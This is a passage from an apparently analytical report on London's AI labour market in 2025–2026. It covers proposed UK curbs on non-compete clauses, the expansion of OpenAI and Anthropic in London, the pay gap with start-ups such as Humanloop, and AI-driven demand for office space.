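On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation on non-compete clauses and said that some companies had gone "too far" with them (James, 2026, *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*). AI start-ups had campaigned for a change. In September Inherent Labs, founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter signed by 20 founders, in which it also called for an end to long notice periods and garden leave, according to a Ukrainian report (Сизов, 2026, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції,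 що розлютили ШІ стартапи*).

Finance and consulting groups wanted the government to reform non-compete clauses instead of abolishing them, Ingham (2026) reported in *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*. Ward-Brennan (2026) argued in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* that employers would just use garden leave more. That objection is serious in DeepMind's case, since the company's longest reported restriction was already a form of garden leave. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government would also look at long notice periods. The Budget later in October gave employers little further detail, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. A new law would in any case come too late to affect OpenAI's hiring in 2025.

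### Investment, jobs and the pressure on start-ups

Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, welcomed OpenAI's expanded London hub as a sign of confidence in British AI research. Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, said he was "delighted" and pointed to the capital's talent and institutions. In the statements City AM reported, neither estimated the jobs or investment Britain would gain.

The new OpenAI and Anthropic offices have room for 1,344 people between them, compared with around 400 staff in spring 2026. But not all of those jobs would be a net gain for Britain. If a researcher moves from DeepMind to OpenAI and DeepMind does not replace them, the number of research jobs in London stays the same. Britain gains more when companies recruit from abroad or train new researchers. Recruiting abroad may have been getting harder. City AM cited figures from the accountancy firm RSM UK showing an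 11 per cent quarterly fall in visa applications from overseas technology workers.

Critics worry that start-ups cannot match the pay. Founders, recruiters and investors told Sifted in 2025 that European start-ups paid about £90,000 to £200,000, while Anthropic offered at least £225,000 for similar jobs. By May 2026 some venture-backed start-ups had begun to hire outside London, or to recruit physicists and mathematicians and train them in AI. Others offered more flexible work or a larger stake in the company. These accounts come mostly from people with an interest in the matter, but the advertised salaries support them.

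Humanloop, for example, was a University College London spinout with customers and venture capital backing. Anthropic hired its leaders and most of its technical staff without buying the company or its intellectual property. The founders may well have preferred their new jobs, but Britain was left with one fewer independent AI company.

The evidence on office space is weaker. AI companies signed for 211,000 square feet in London in 2025 and 565,000 in the first four months of 2026, according to Constantin. Business Quarter's *AI companies drive London office demand* (2026) put the total for the first half of 2026 at more than 700,000 square feet and reported greater competition for prime central locations. OpenAI's King's Cross lease was about an eighth of that total. These figures show rising demand, but not how many start-ups had to move or pay more. They are also little help in judging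 OpenAI's effect in 2025, when it had not yet taken a permanent office.

Large laboratories can also help start-ups by training people who later leave to found them. Ineffable and Inherent Labs both came out of DeepMind. OpenAI's London team is too new and small to have helped start-ups much in this way, and it probably had little direct effect on the supply of researchers in 2025. It could still have pushed up pay across the city, because a DeepMind researcher with an offer from OpenAI can ask for a rise without changing jobs.
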